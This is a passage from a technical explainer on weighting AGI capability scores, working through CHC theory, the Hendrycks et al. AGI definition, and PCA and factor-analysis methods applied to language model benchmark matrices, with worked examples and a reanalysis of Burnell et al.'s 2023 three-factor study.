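# Deriving capability weights from factor analyses of language model benchmark results

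## Why an AGI score needs weights and where they can come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose term for an AI system whose intellectual abilities are about as broad as a person's. Researchers have proposed many definitions, and a few of them produce a score for how close a system is to AGI by testing a range of abilities and adding up the results. This requires weights, which set how much each ability counts towards the total. People usually choose the weights by hand. Another way is to collect the test results of many language models, use statistics to find the few dimensions along which the models mostly differ, and weight each ability by how much it contributes to those dimensions.

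After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties.

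### From benchmarks to a total

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A score matrix records the results of many models on many benchmarks, with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The benchmarks in one analysis are called its battery. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) lists benchmarks that batteries usually include, such as MMLU (exam questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K (school math word problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks), and notes that people take performance across them as evidence for or against "general" intelligence.

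To turn one row of the matrix into one number, multiply each score by a weight and add the products:

S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here aᵢ is the model's score on benchmark i, wᵢ is the weight of that benchmark, and the weights sum to 1. Suppose model A scores 90% in mathematics and 40% in memory, while model B scores 60% in both. With equal weights, A leads 65 to 60. With the same scores but a 70% weight on memory, B leads 60 to 55.

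A plain average of n benchmark scores still has weights, each equal to 1/n. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices of national performance, notes that equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'". It also warns about double counting, where two indicators measure nearly the same thing and that thing gets both their weights. In a plain average of five mathematics benchmarks and one memory benchmark, mathematics gets five-sixths of the weight, a choice made by whoever selected the benchmarks, perhaps without noticing.

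If benchmarks are grouped into categories that count equally, the choice of categories still determines how much each benchmark counts. Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of AI models that has since been revised, gave equal weight to four categories: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general. Programming counted for a quarter of the total score because the index's makers chose it as one of the four categories. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*, the top three models scored 50, 49 and 48, so a different grouping could easily have produced a different leader.

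### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities

Psychologists have studied similar tables for more than a century, with people in the rows and mental tests in the columns. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and this pattern of positive correlations among all the tests is called the positive manifold. Some of the correlations are stronger than others. For example, vocabulary correlates more strongly with general knowledge than with reaction time.

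Factor analysis explains such a pattern with a small number of unobserved dimensions, called factors. Each test has a loading on each factor, a number for how strongly the two are related. When several tests load heavily on the same factor, psychologists interpret it as a broad ability, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) or processing speed. The broad abilities also correlate with each other, and a further round of analysis can place a single general factor, *g*, above them.

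Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges human abilities in three levels, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones in the middle and *g* at the top. Its main empirical support came from Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the name in 1999 so that teams working on two intelligence tests could discuss their shared model. Horn and Carroll never agreed about *g*. Horn regarded it as a statistical abstraction with no matching mechanism in the brain. Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, but conceded in print that it could be "merely a mathematical artifact".

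McGrew defines the measurable version of *g* as the factor that accounts for the largest single source of common variance in a collection of tests. Variance here means differences between the people who took the tests, so an ability that everyone in the sample had equally would not contribute to *g*, however much people depended on it.

### An AGI score with ten equal parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which McGrew co-authored, bases an AGI score on CHC theory. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper names ten abilities, describes tasks for each, and awards up to 10 percentage points per ability, "to prioritize breadth". A total of 100% means AGI. Anyone can grade a system against the task descriptions, using the best tests available rather than a fixed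 dataset, so two graders may reach somewhat different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | What the tasks cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
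| On-the-spot reasoning | deduction, induction, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information across sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without made-up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
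| Speed | reading, writing, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores for only these two models, so the table is out of date as a description of AI. It is still a good worked example because the profile is so uneven.

The ten abilities are adapted from CHC theory. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), an earlier paper by McGrew lists 16 broad abilities, and the AGI definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. The definition also splits McGrew's single ability for long-term storage and retrieval in two, and combines reaction time and processing speed, which McGrew lists separately, under "speed". The split has some precedent, since McGrew reports a recent proposal to divide the memory ability in much the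 same way. But it also doubles the weight of long-term memory relative to each other ability. If storage and retrieval are counted as one ability among nine equal ones, GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 61%.

The weights are unequal below the level of the ten abilities. Within reasoning, induction is worth 4 points and planning 1, and within auditory processing, speech recognition is worth 4 and musical judgement 1. The speed score consists of ten small tests worth 1 point each.

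The categories in this definition therefore come from human factor analysis, but Hendrycks and colleagues chose the weights by judgement. CHC theory doesn't imply that broad abilities count equally, and in human data some load much more heavily on *g* than others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, makes the same distinction. It treats CHC theory as independent evidence because nobody devised the theory to reach a verdict about AI, but it classes the weighting and the adaptation of the tests as discretionary choices that authors need to disclose. Hendrycks and colleagues disclose their weighting, calling it "one of many possible configurations", and recommend publishing the whole profile next to the total.

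The choice of weights matters more for some claims than for others. A system with full marks on all ten abilities scores 100% under any weights, so the weights cannot affect whether such a system counts as AGI. They also cannot put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, which scores at least as high on every line of the table. But they do determine how far from AGI a system appears to be. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so its total could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the weights.

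Forecasts of the score also depend on the weights. In Khoja and Hiscott's *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, estimates a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. With ten equal weights, such a model must earn more than half the points for every ability. If memory storage were worth only 4 points, a model that could store nothing could still reach 96%.

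The total also depends on how the scores are combined. In a weighted sum, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, and the weights determine how much. Under equal weights, ten points in mathematics offset a complete absence of long-term storage. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also computes geometric means of the same GPT-4 and GPT-5 results, which involves multiplying the scores and taking a root. Strictly applied, a geometric mean gives zero to any system that scores zero on one part.

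### Judgement, people and machines

Weights for an AGI score can come from judgement, differences among people, or differences among machines. Makers of national indices have long used both judgement and statistics. *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the Corruption Perceptions Index with equal weights, the Environmental Performance Index with weights from expert opinion, and a 2015 index of information and communication technology with weights from principal component analysis, a method related to factor analysis.

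Setting weights by judgement lets anyone see what was decided and why, but a critic who prefers other weights has no evidence to appeal to, and neither do the people who chose them. One response is to avoid computing a total score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes ten faculties of its own, including attention, metacognition and social cognition. For each one, it would report the share of a representative sample of adults that a system outperforms. Scoring above the human median on all ten would be one milestone, and reaching the 99th percentile on all ten would be a higher one. This removes the need for weights between faculties but not within each faculty, where several tasks still have to produce one score. Burnell and colleagues say there are many ways to combine them.

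Differences among people offer something firmer than opinion. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting "isn't neutral" because it amounts to a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. He would start instead from human loadings on *g*, and blend them with assumptions about which abilities depend on which:

w = λg + (1 − λ)s

In this formula, g is an ability's share of the human loadings, s is its share according to the assumed dependencies, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9, so the human data count for more than the assumed dependencies. Reynolds gives one illustrative set of weights: 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6% for speed. Applying these weights to the table above raises GPT-4's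 score from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 64%.

Reynolds's main complaint about equal weights is that they penalize a system with no long-term storage too lightly, since a mind that cannot retain anything lacks something essential. Yet his own weights cut that penalty from 10 points to 7. Human loadings measure how an ability varies with other abilities among people, nearly all of whom can form lasting memories, so they are a poor guide to a mind that cannot. Reynolds acknowledges that the loadings are correlational, and would like to add experiments that degrade or improve one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the rest.

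The remaining source of weights is differences among machines. Researchers can apply the factor analysis that psychologists use on people's test scores to language models' benchmark scores, and compute weights from how those scores rise and fall together. This has the advantage of using evidence about AI systems rather than humans. It also does not require assuming that machine abilities divide up as human ones do, and it can detect when several benchmarks measure much the same thing.

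The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* describes how such methods work on data about countries. They give the largest loadings to the indicators that vary most. This is desirable for comparing countries, because an indicator on which they are all alike cannot explain why some do better. However, correlations need not reflect an indicator's real influence, the results can change when new countries are added, and indicators that do not correlate with the others lose most of their weight.

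Those terms may be acceptable for ranking AI models, but they are less obviously suited to defining AGI. Of the 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, reasoning, mathematics and hearing account for 19, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed account for none. Two models are far too few for a factor analysis, but the pattern illustrates the difficulty. An ability that every model lacks doesn't help distinguish the models from each other, yet it may be what separates all of them from a well-educated adult.

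## How a table of scores becomes a set of weights

To turn a score matrix into weights, an analyst puts the benchmarks on a common scale, computes the correlation between every pair, decides how many dimensions to keep, fits them, usually rotates them, and then works out a formula that gives each model a score. Most steps involve a choice, and some of the choices change the weights a lot. Three made-up benchmarks can show how: two mathematics tests, A and B, and a memory test, C.

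### From scores to correlations

If models range from 20% to 90% on one benchmark and from 80% to 90% on another, the first has far more variance, and any method that looks for variance will favour it. *Configural Analysis in Component Space*, a statistical methods paper, therefore makes standardising the first step, so that differences in variance do not lead to unequal contributions. To standardise a benchmark, subtract its average from each score and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of spread:

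z = (score − average) / standard deviation

Every benchmark then has an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

The final weights apply to these standardised scores, so one raw percentage point on a benchmark is worth the benchmark's weight divided by its standard deviation. If A and C have the same weight, but A has a standard deviation of 20 points and C one of 5, a one-point gain on C raises a model's total four times as much as a one-point gain on A. A benchmark on which all models score the same drops out during standardisation because its standard deviation is zero.

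Put the standardised scores of n models in a table Z. The correlation matrix is

R = ZᵀZ / (n − 1)

where Zᵀ is Z with its rows and columns swapped. R has one row and one column per benchmark. For the example, take these correlations:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The weights depend on the data only through the correlation matrix R, so two batteries with the same correlations get the same weights, even if one tests mathematics and memory and the other tests spelling and chess.

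Some analysts first check whether the benchmarks share enough variance to be worth analysing. The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the correlations between pairs of benchmarks with those that remain after controlling for the other benchmarks. Guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* recommend at least 0.60, and the example comes to 0.69. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to two sets of features of how AI agents act and write, and got 0.89 and 0.70.

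### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of scores that has the largest variance. If w is the list of weights, the variance of the weighted sum is wᵀRw. Larger weights would always give more variance, so PCA requires the squared weights to add up to 1. The best weights then satisfy

Rw = λw

where λ is the largest number for which this equation has a solution other than zero. In the language of matrix algebra, w is the leading eigenvector of R and λ is its eigenvalue. The weighted sum is the first principal component, and λ is its variance.

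An easy way to find w is to start with equal weights and keep multiplying by R. Starting from 1, 1, 1, the first multiplication just adds up each row, which gives 2.4, 2.4 and 2.2. The second gives:

- A: 1 × 2.4 + 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.6 × 2.2 = 5.64
- B: the same, 5.64
- C: 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.6 × 2.4 + 1 × 2.2 = 5.08

The proportions have nearly stopped changing and settle at 1 : 1 : 0.897, which gives weights of 34.5%, 34.5% and 31.0%. The eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.897 = 2.34. Three standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 2.34 / 3 = 78% of it.

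C gets almost as much weight as the others despite its weaker correlations because its row includes a 1, C's correlation with itself, which is larger than anything else there. PCA treats all of a benchmark's variance as variance to capture, including the part that no other benchmark shares. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes PCA as a factor model with the error term set to zero. Using PCA on language model scores amounts to assuming that no benchmark has quirks of phrasing or answer format that affect scores on that benchmark alone.

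There are as many components as benchmarks. In the example, the second component has an eigenvalue of 0.46 and mostly contrasts C with A and B. The third has an eigenvalue of 0.20 and contrasts A with B.

### How many dimensions to keep

The oldest common way to decide how many components to keep is the Kaiser rule, which keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single benchmark. In the example, the rule keeps one component. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* applies it to five benchmarks and 19 models and also keeps one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger matrix of 60 models and 44 benchmarks. It combines the rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance, and keeps eight.

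The Kaiser rule has long had a poor reputation. According to slides from Psychometrika, a journal of statistical psychology, the psychologist Chet Harris disdainfully called the package of PCA, the Kaiser rule and a standard rotation "Little Jiffy". *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains that eigenvalues above 1 also turn up by chance, so the rule regularly keeps too many factors. With 60 models and 44 columns of random numbers, about 18 of the 44 eigenvalues would be above 1 and the largest would be above 3. Real benchmark results differ from random numbers because a strong first factor uses up variance and leaves less for the rest. The Kaiser rule is therefore weak evidence for the eight factors of Maimon and colleagues, though they may well be real.

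John Horn, the psychologist behind the H in CHC theory, proposed a fix in 1965 called parallel analysis:

1. Generate many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of each random table.
3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random ones, the second with the second, and so on.
4. Keep factors for as long as the real eigenvalue is higher than the average random one or, more strictly, higher than 95% of them.

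Zhao and colleagues used 500 random tables and the 95% threshold. In the A, B, C example with 50 models, random data would give a largest eigenvalue of about 1.2 on average, so the eigenvalue of 2.34 passes easily and the one of 0.46 does not.

Parallel analysis does well in tests where the right answer is known. In *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches*, simulated test results for 200 people had four true factors. The Kaiser rule found too many with PCA and tended to find too few with factor analysis, while parallel analysis came very close to the true number. But its random tables have independent rows, and many language models are lightly modified copies of others. A matrix with 500 models may therefore contain far fewer than 500 independent cases, which makes the chance threshold too low. In a very large sample, parallel analysis will also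 keep factors that are real but too small to matter.

The Hull method is meant to deal with small factors. The analyst fits the model with one factor, then two, then three, and plots how well each version fits against the number of parameters it uses. The analyst then chooses the point where the curve bends most sharply, because further factors improve the fit very little for the parameters they add. Parallel analysis and the Hull method can disagree about the same data. In *Psychometric evaluation of the Bangla-Translated Rotter’s Internal-External Scale through classical test theory*, a study of a questionnaire on how far people feel in control of their lives, parallel analysis gave two factors and the Hull method gave one.

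Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) call choosing the number of factors "probably the most critical subjective decision" in this kind of analysis. For language models, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) concludes that the number of factors beyond the general one depends as much on the rule used to choose it as on the data. The measurement guidelines recommend using several rules and reporting the results of all of them, even when they disagree.

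### Factor analysis

Factor analysis starts from a model of where scores come from. Each standardised score is a sum of factors, each multiplied by a loading, plus a part specific to that benchmark. If this is right, the correlations must have the form

R = ΛΓΛᵀ + Ψ

Here Λ is the table of loadings, with a row per benchmark and a column per factor. Γ holds the correlations between the factors. Ψ has each benchmark's uniqueness on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A benchmark's uniqueness is the share of its variance that the factors do not explain, and the rest is its communality. When the factors are uncorrelated, a benchmark's communality is the sum of its squared loadings.

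With a single factor, Γ is just 1, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Call the loadings of the three benchmarks a, b and c. Then:

- ab = 0.8
- ac = 0.6
- bc = 0.6

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a² = 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 0.8, so a = 0.89. By symmetry, b is also 0.89. For C, c² = 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.45, so c = 0.67.

| | Loading | Communality | Uniqueness |
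|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **B** | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| **C** | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The factor explains (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.45) / 3 = 68% of the total variance, compared with 78% for the first principal component. It explains less because it leaves out the variance specific to each benchmark.

Larger batteries have more correlations than loadings, so no exact solution exists and a computer has to search for the best fit. Maimon and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both used principal axis factoring, which works like PCA with a different diagonal:

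1. Guess each benchmark's communality, usually from how well the other benchmarks predict it.
2. Replace the 1s on the diagonal of R with these guesses.
3. Compute the leading eigenvectors and multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue. These are the loadings.
4. Add up each benchmark's squared loadings to get new communalities, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

In the example, the first guesses are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.40. One round moves them to 0.74, 0.74 and 0.45, and they eventually settle at the values in the table.

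C might have a uniqueness of 0.55 because many of its questions are mislabelled, or because it measures a real ability that A and B don't. Factor analysis sets aside this variance in both cases. Testing each model on a second version of C would help separate the two explanations. If the models kept the same order on both versions, most of the 0.55 would reflect real differences between them, which anyone building an AGI score would presumably want to count.

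### From loadings to scoring weights

A benchmark's scoring weight has to reflect how much it adds once the other benchmarks are included. Its loading can't be used as the weight, because a loading describes only how closely the benchmark follows the factor when considered by itself.

Nobody can observe a model's standing on a factor, so it has to be estimated from the benchmark scores. The usual method is regression, which chooses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. With one factor, the weights are

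R⁻¹Λ

where R⁻¹ is the inverse of R. (With several correlated factors the formula becomes R⁻¹ΛΓ.) In the one-factor model these weights are proportional to each benchmark's loading divided by its uniqueness, which makes the arithmetic short:

- A: 0.894 / 0.20 = 4.47
- B: 0.894 / 0.20 = 4.47
- C: 0.671 / 0.55 = 1.22

The total is 10.16, so the shares are 44%, 44% and 12%. A's loading is only a third larger than C's, but its weight is almost four times as large because A measures the factor with much less noise. Similarly, an average of two thermometer readings should give more weight to the more accurate thermometer.

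In PCA, the first component's loadings are its weights multiplied by a single constant, so either set gives the same percentages. Someone who learned the method on PCA may easily use loadings as weights in factor analysis too, where this is wrong.

The difference in weights can change which model scores higher. Suppose model X is one standard deviation above average on A and B and one below average on C, while model Y is half a standard deviation above average on all three. Y leads by 0.50 to 0.38 with the PCA weights, but X leads by 0.76 to 0.50 with the factor-analysis weights.

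Software settings also affect the weights somewhat. When two benchmarks are nearly identical, R⁻¹ can produce huge weights of opposite sign. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of R before inverting it. Making the same change in the example shifts the weights from 44%, 44% and 12% to 43%, 43% and 15%.

### Overlapping benchmarks

One-factor analysis can make double counting worse by giving more weight to indicators that overlap. In the example, it gives A and B, which overlap the most, 88% of the total weight, compared with 67% in a plain average. The model has only one factor, so it has to treat their high correlation as a sign that both measure that factor well. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, by contrast, describes the weights from PCA and factor analysis as a correction for overlap, and adds that they are "not a measure of the theoretical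 importance" of an indicator.

A different model reproduces R just as well as the first. In this model, A, B and C all load 0.775 on a general factor, which contributes 0.775 × 0.775 = 0.6 to the correlation between each pair. A and B also share a second factor for mathematics, which adds the remaining 0.2 to their correlation. But the regression weights for this general factor are 29% for A, 29% for B and 43% for C, so C goes from having the smallest weight to having the largest.

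No analysis of these three correlations can show which model is right. A larger battery with several mathematics benchmarks and several memory benchmarks could, if the analyst allows for more than one factor. So the number of factors matters even to people who only care about the general factor.

### Rotation

With two or more factors, the loadings are not unique. A researcher can rotate the factors, replacing them with mixtures of the originals, and the new loadings reproduce R exactly as well as the old ones. For uncorrelated factors, rotation multiplies Λ by a matrix T with TTᵀ = I (the matrix equivalent of 1), so ΛT(ΛT)ᵀ = ΛΛᵀ. Communalities and uniquenesses also stay the same.

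Take four new benchmarks, two of coding and two of translation. Benchmarks of the same kind correlate at 0.74, and benchmarks of different kinds at 0.24. Here are two sets of loadings that fit these correlations perfectly:

| | Before rotation: factor 1 | Before rotation: factor 2 | After rotation: factor 1 | After rotation: factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each coding benchmark** | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
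| **Each translation benchmark** | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| **Share of explained variance** | 66% | 34% | 50% | 50% |

The unrotated solution has a general factor and a second factor that contrasts coding with translation. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives a coding factor and a translation factor of equal size. A third solution lets the factors correlate. Each benchmark then loads 0.86 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate at 0.32. All three solutions fit equally well, so one researcher may report that machines have a dominant general ability while another reports two separate skills from the same data.

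Researchers usually choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret. The most common, varimax, keeps the factors uncorrelated and spreads out each factor's squared loadings as much as possible, so that a few benchmarks load heavily on it and the rest barely load at all. The "after" columns here show the loadings after varimax. Promax starts from a varimax solution but allows the factors to correlate.

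The rotated example also shows that loadings and scoring weights can have opposite signs. Translation benchmarks have a loading of 0.14 on the coding factor but a regression weight of −0.06. The weight is negative because, once the coding scores are known, a high translation score suggests that some of the coding success came from something other than the coding factor.

### Shares of variance as weights

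When an analysis keeps several factors, makers of indices often combine them into one total by weighting each factor by its share of the explained variance. This share is a third quantity called a "weight". *Chapter 6 Weights*, the documentation of one such index, recommends these PCA weights because they reduce the risk of subjective bias.

But these shares change with rotation. If they are applied to the four benchmarks before rotation, with factors scored by regression, each coding benchmark gets 41% of the total weight and each translation benchmark gets 9%. After rotation, each of the four gets 25%. Nothing in the correlations justifies the unequal weights, since swapping coding and translation would leave the correlations unchanged. The direction of a factor is also arbitrary, so the second factor's signs could equally have been reversed, which would have given each translation benchmark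 the 41%.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* gives a more careful method and applies it to eight indicators of technological achievement in 23 countries. It extracts four factors with PCA, rotates them, and squares the loadings to remove the signs. It then assigns each indicator to the factor on which it loads most. University education, for example, accounts for 0.77 of the squared loadings on a factor that accounts for 0.17 of the explained variance. Multiplying the two gives 0.13, and rescaling so that all eight weights sum to 1 raises it to 0.16.

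The Handbook then repeats the exercise with the same countries and indicators but fits the factors with a different method, maximum likelihood. The weight of university education falls from 16% to 2%, and the weight of telephones rises from 8% to 15%.

Published variance shares need care because they can be percentages of different totals. Some are percentages of all the variance in the scores, while others, such as those in the table of rotated loadings, are percentages of only the variance that the factors explain. If a single factor explains 68% of all the variance and there are no other factors, its share of the explained variance is 100%.

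For A, B and C, the methods so far give these weights:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of standardised scores | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| PCA coefficients | 35% | 35% | 31% |
| Squared PCA loadings, as in the Handbook | 36% | 36% | 29% |
| Factor-score coefficients, one factor | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| Factor-score coefficients, general factor plus mathematics | 29% | 29% | 43% |

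PCA stays close to a plain average, as it tends to when all the correlations are fairly high and similar. Factor analysis differs more from a plain average, in a direction that depends on the model. Maimon and colleagues tried both methods on real benchmark results and found little agreement between the two beyond the first dimension.

### Single questions and the ends of the scale

All of these methods take a benchmark score as a single number, but it is really an average over hundreds of questions. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, models the questions themselves. In the version that Kearns uses, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

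p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. The discrimination α sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability, and acts much like a loading. The guessing rate c is the chance of guessing correctly, such as 0.25 with four options. Kearns extends the formula from questions to whole benchmarks by assuming that all questions in a benchmark are equally difficult.

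The curve relating ability to expected score is S-shaped, while PCA and factor analysis assume a straight line. With a guessing rate of 0, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, the expected score rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% as ability goes from 0 to 4 in equal steps. The first step adds 23 points and the last adds 3. On a benchmark that most models have nearly mastered, real differences in ability therefore produce only small differences in score, which a few mislabelled questions can hide.

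Ceiling and floor effects can create factors that don't correspond to any ability. Scores on easy benchmarks level off near the maximum among strong models, and scores on hard ones level off near the minimum among weak models. Two easy benchmarks will then correlate more strongly with each other than with a hard one, even if all three depend on the same ability. A linear factor analysis may produce two factors as a result, one for easy benchmarks and one for hard ones.

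A partial remedy is to straighten the curve before computing R. Kearns replaces each score s with a rescaled version of

log((s − c) / (1 − s))

which stretches out both ends. With four answer options, going from 97% to 98% then counts for about eight times as much as going from 60% to 61%. On real benchmark results, Kearns found that factor models fitted better after this change. The formula breaks down for a model that scores 100%, or that does no better than guessing, so an analyst has to adjust such scores by hand or leave them out.

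## Analyses that find several distinct capabilities

According to Kearns, the first factor analysis of language model abilities was *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). Its lead author, Ryan Burnell, later led Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The models it covers are obsolete, but the 2023 study is small enough that a reader can redo much of the arithmetic, and some of its problems recur in larger studies.

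### Three factors in 29 early models

Burnell and colleagues took their scores from HELM, a collection of benchmark results from Stanford University. The 29 models came out between 2020 and early 2023 and included GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 versions that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The researchers kept 27 of HELM's 34 tasks, dropping those with missing results, those with no clear link to a mental ability, and one of two nearly identical versions of a question-answering test.

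The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and all but a handful of the correlations were positive. The Hull method suggested three factors. The researchers fitted them with a rotation that lets factors correlate, and together the three explained 82% of the variance:

| Factor | Typical tasks | Share of variance | Correlation with log of model size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
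| **Comprehension** | answering questions about a passage, summarising news | 33% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| **Reasoning** | mathematics problems, spotting patterns | 31% | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| **Language modelling** | predicting the next word, recognising grammatical sentences | 17% | 0.49 | −0.50 |

Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22, which, with 29 models, is compatible with no relationship.

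The paper lists the shares as 0.33, 0.31 and 0.17 for factors 1, 2 and 3, but everywhere else factor 2 is language modelling and factor 3 is reasoning, which would make reasoning's share 0.17. The loadings show that reasoning's share is 0.31, as in the table here. Squaring them and averaging over the 27 tasks gives 0.29 for comprehension, 0.27 for reasoning and 0.15 for language modelling. Adding the part that comes from correlations between the factors raises these to 0.33, 0.31 and 0.17.

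The three-factor model explained 82% of the variance but fitted the data badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want a value above 0.90 or 0.95. Its root mean square error of approximation was 0.26, where 0 is a perfect fit and researchers usually want a value below about 0.08. These indices test whether the three factors account for the whole pattern of correlations, and the factors left a good deal of it unexplained. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit because they had only 29 language models from which to estimate 351 correlations.

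They therefore repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, determines the number of factors itself, and assigns each task to one factor or to none. This analysis also found three factors, with similar loadings. That is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on the statistical method, but both analyses used the same 29 models, so they can't show whether other models would give the same factors.

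Several tasks loaded on factors where nobody would have put them:

- BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, had the two highest loadings on reasoning, at 1.01 and 1.03. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate.)
- CivilComments, which involves recognising toxic comments, loaded 0.83 on reasoning.
- Two tests of deductive reasoning, bAbI and Dyck, loaded only 0.40 and 0.28 on reasoning.
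- A set of questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, loaded 0.46 on reasoning, and the Bayesian method assigned it to no factor.

Burnell and colleagues suggest that BBQ and TruthfulQA require a model to work out an answer on the spot instead of relying on stored knowledge. The published factor scores point to another explanation. Two InstructGPT models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, score 3.1 and 3.6 standard deviations above average on reasoning. The next model scores 1.0, and most of the rest are slightly below zero. These two models account for 78% of the factor's variance, calculated by squaring and adding all 29 scores. Any task on which they far outperformed the others would load on this factor, whether or not it required reasoning. The factor might represent reasoning or whatever OpenAI changed between GPT-3 and those two models.

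### What the variance shares would do as weights

Burnell and colleagues wanted to replace dozens of tasks with a few that measure each factor well, and did not propose weights for a total score. The common practice of weighting factors by their shares of the explained variance would give comprehension 41%, reasoning 38% and language modelling 21%.

Each weight is close to the share of tasks that have their highest loading on that capability. Of the 27 tasks, twelve (44%) have their highest loading on comprehension, ten (37%) on reasoning and five (19%) on language modelling.

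If HELM had included eight pure language-modelling tasks instead of four, and the new ones had the same loadings as the old ones, the weight of language modelling would be 31% instead of 21%, while comprehension would fall to 36% and reasoning to 33%. Some models would change rank, even though the models themselves would be the same. With the original weights and the published factor scores, the larger version of Cohere's Command beta scores 0.67 and AI21's J1-Grande v2 beta scores 0.55. With the new weights, J1-Grande v2 beta scores 0.54 and Command beta scores 0.52.

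Giving language modelling a fifth of the total would also be strange, because this ability tends to get worse when developers make a model more useful. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, was associated with lower scores on the language-modelling factor and higher scores on reasoning. The two smallest InstructGPT models had by far the lowest language-modelling scores in the sample.

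### Eight factors in 60 models

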